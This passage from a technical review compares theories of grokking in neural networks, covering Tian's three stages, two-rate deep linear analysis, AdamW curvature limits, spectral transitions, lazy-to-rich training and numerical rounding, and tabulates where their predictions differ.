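Tian's theorem about repulsion between similar hidden units is part of a larger theory that divides learning in two-layer networks into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Then the hidden units begin to learn useful features independently. Finally, the units interact, and similar ones repel each other. The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay.

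Xu tested this prediction on the two-layer networks with squaring units:

| Weight decay | Grokking epoch | Weight decay × epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,527 | 0.015 |
| 0.00005 | 312 | 0.016 |
| 0.0001 | 174 | 0.017 |
| 0.0002 | 101 | 0.020 |
| 0.0005 | 102 | 0.051 |

The first row is a single run, and the others are medians of five runs. The product is nearly constant when the decay is weak, as the theory predicts, but beyond 0.0002 stronger decay no longer speeds up grokking.

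The timescale set by the product $\eta\lambda$ depends on the optimiser. If a decay of 0.0002 had acted directly on the weights in these runs, it would have shrunk them by only 0.002% in 100 steps, so it must have acted through the gradient, which Adam rescales.

Xu's alarm for the update gap went off only after these networks had generalised, and it never went off in the ReLU networks that grokked. The update gap is therefore not a general sign of Tian's stages, and it is not the cause of the transition between them.

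### Two rates in deep linear networks

In *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) separate the time a network needs to fit its labels from the time it needs to simplify its representation. They study deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear step in between, so the network is equivalent to one matrix $A$.

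For the first process, they assume that the gap between the correct answer's score and the others grows steadily. The loss then falls exponentially, so making it 100 times smaller takes a fixed number of extra steps. For the second, they assume that the loss with its weight-decay penalty becomes very flat near the final solution, so the remaining distance shrinks only as a power of time. In one case covered by their theorem, making this distance 100 times smaller takes ten times as long. This difference in rates would produce a long delay, but both rates follow almost directly from the assumptions.

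The two assumptions also cannot hold at the same time, because a lead that grows forever requires $A$ to grow without limit, while the second assumption has $A$ settling at a finite matrix. They can hold in sequence if the lead grows until the loss is small and $A$ then settles, but the theorem does not derive this switch.

Another difficulty is that Tan and colleagues represent weight decay as a penalty applied directly to $A$. For a network with $L$ layers, the penalty is proportional to $\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$, where $s_i$ are the singular values of $A$. Adding this penalty to the loss gives the same lowest-loss solutions as weight decay, but different training dynamics. With four layers, the penalty shrinks a singular value of 0.01 about 1,000 times faster, relative to its size, than a singular value of 1. In a real network, weight decay multiplies every layer by the same factor, which shrinks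 all the singular values of $A$ in proportion. Their analysis is therefore a better guide to where a deep linear network ends up than to how long it takes to get there.

They also trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 and found that a measure of rank fell late in training, as the test loss improved, which broadly agrees with their account. However, Truong's networks generalised long before their embeddings had finished compressing, so simplification does not have to be complete for grokking to occur.

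### Waiting for the optimiser to tolerate a sharp solution

Another theory attributes the delay to AdamW itself. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by $\sqrt v+\epsilon$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It can therefore settle only where the curvature of the loss is below about

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\left(\sqrt v+\epsilon\right).$$

With $\eta=0.0001$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, this limit is 0.0002 if $v$ is zero and 20 if $\sqrt v$ is 0.001. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, propose that the generalising solution is at first too sharply curved for AdamW, which delays generalisation until $v$ grows. This mechanism is a form of the edge of stability, not of the spectral edge.

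In their networks for addition modulo 41, the curvature at the generalising solution was 721 times the initial limit, and the delay lasted about 200,000 steps. But they calculate the initial limit from $\epsilon$ alone, and the large gradients at the start of training make the real limit much higher. $v$ also cannot build up over 200,000 steps, because at their settings the contribution of past gradients to it shrinks by 63% every 1,000 steps. It can rise only if the gradients grow, so the theory still has to explain why and when they do. The weight-decay timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 100,000 steps at these settings, so weight decay alone could account for a delay of this length.

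Acharya and Dhakal also conclude that generalisation requires an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW, but Pracher and colleagues' networks grokked modular addition with plain gradient descent. The dependence on the modulus does not hold in other experiments either. Acharya and Dhakal's networks failed below modulus 23 and showed no delay from modulus 67 upwards, but Kim's network grokked addition modulo 17, and the standard examples of grokking use moduli 97 and 113.

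### How outlying directions form in the weights

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, derive when a learned direction first becomes visible in a weight matrix. Their simplest model is a linear network that starts with random weights $W_0$ and learns a rank-1 target matrix $W^*$ from unlimited data, without weight decay. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, its weights are

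$$W_t=(1-\eta)^t\,W_0+\big[1-(1-\eta)^t\big]\,W^*.$$

The random part shrinks while the target grows. At a critical time, one singular value separates from the rest, which is the BBP transition applied to weights. If $r$ is the ratio of rows to columns and $\sigma$ is the scale of the initial weights, this happens at step

$$t_c=\frac{\ln(1+r^{1/4}\sigma)}{-\ln(1-\eta)}.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $r=0.5$, the direction appears at about step 61 for $\sigma=1$ and step 223 for $\sigma=10$.

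The loss falls by about 2% per step throughout training, so the model learns no faster once the direction has appeared. By the critical time, the loss has fallen by 70% for $\sigma=1$ and by 99% for $\sigma=10$. The gap opens once the target has grown larger than the initial noise, which takes longer when the noise is larger. This may help explain why the gap in Xu's query matrices was still small when the networks grokked brackets and commands.

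In this model, a gap appears in the updates long before the weights show an outlying direction. Every update is proportional to $W^*-W_0$, so any window of updates has rank 1 from the first step. The model also never groks, because with unlimited data there is no separate training set to memorise. It supports Xu's idea that learning can produce a spectral gap, but not the idea that the gap sets the time of generalisation.

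### Grokking without weight decay

In the two-weight model, only weight decay moves $y$, but a weak gradient would have the same effect. Suppose the weight decay is replaced by a term $\tfrac12(0.001)y^2$ in the training loss, as if some training examples depended very slightly on $y$. With $\eta=0.1$, $y$ again shrinks by 0.01% per step, and test accuracy jumps at about the same time. The training loss falls from 0.508 to about 0.008 within 50 steps, then takes thousands more to disappear. Amir's proofs use this kind of difference in learning speed. Weight decay is necessary only if the training loss is completely flat along the slow direction.

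Some real networks also grok without explicit regularisation, including the one in the original division example. Andrey Gromov reported in 2023 that a two-layer network did so on modular arithmetic.

Tanish​q Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network on polynomial regression by plain gradient descent, and it grokked without weight decay. They attribute grokking to a change from lazy training, in which the network fits the data while its features stay almost the same, to rich training, in which the features change too. Multiplying a network's output by a large number makes training lazier. With a multiplier of 100, for example, the output before multiplication needs to change by only 0.01 to change the answer by 1. According to Pracher and colleagues, Kumar's group could induce or remove grokking on polynomial regression, handwritten digits and modular addition by adjusting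 how lazy training was.

These results support the view of Pracher and colleagues that features can change after a network fits its data. They also show that something other than an error left by weight decay can drive the change. A lazy network may still have a small error in the parts of the target that its initial features represent poorly, and the gradient from that error can slowly improve the features.

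Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain why many other networks fail to grok without weight decay. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, a network that already answers its training examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, without changing any answers. Eventually the scores become so large that the computer rounds the loss to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, $1+e^{-17}$ rounds to exactly 1. Learning then stalls, sometimes before the network has generalised. When Prieto's group changed the loss calculation to avoid this rounding, networks grokked without regularisation. The group also sped up generalisation by removing the part of the gradient that only scales up the weights.

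If some of Xu's control networks, which were trained without weight decay, stalled because of rounding, the stall could explain why they had no gap. Networks modified in the way Prieto's group describes would be better controls, because they can grok without weight decay. If $g_{23}$ fell before those networks generalised, the fall would be a more general precursor of grokking. If it did not, the fall in Xu's networks would probably reflect weight decay.

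### Where the predictions differ

| Theory | Effect of weight decay on the delay | No weight decay | Higher learning rate | Larger initial scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-decay clock (Kim) | Proportional to $1/\lambda$ | Never generalises | Shorter delay | Slightly longer delay |
| Feature learning from weight decay (Pracher and colleagues) | About $1/\lambda$, then no grokking above a cut-off | No late feature learning | Shorter, until training becomes unstable | Depends on how well the initial features suit the task |
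| Three stages (Tian) | Proportional to $1/\lambda$ | Did not grok in Xu's test | Not tested by Xu | Not tested by Xu |
| Two rates (Tan and colleagues) | No explicit law | No penalty to simplify the solution | Shorter | No explicit law |
| Sharp solution (Acharya and Dhakal) | Stronger decay shortens it | No explicit law | Longer, if the gradients stay the same size | No explicit law |
| Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | Not essential | Can grok | Shorter | Longer, if it makes training lazier |
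| Numerical stability (Prieto and colleagues) | Can prevent a stall | Can grok if rounding does not stop learning | No explicit law | No explicit law |
| Spectral edge (Xu) | No fixed relation | No fixed prediction | Shorter, if curvature and gradients stay the same | No fixed relation |

The sharp-solution theory differs from most of the others in its prediction about the learning rate, and the evidence is against it. In experiments by Kim and by Pracher and colleagues, higher learning rates made networks generalise earlier, up to the rate at which training became unstable.

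A more direct test of whether weight decay sets the delay would be to rescale the slow part of a real network's weights after the network has fitted its training data. Kim's formula predicts that doubling this part would add $\ln 2$ times the basic timescale to the delay while barely changing the network's outputs on the training data. Kim has confirmed this in the linear model but not yet in a neural network. Measuring the update gap in the same experiment would show whether the gap moves with the new grokking time or stays where it was.
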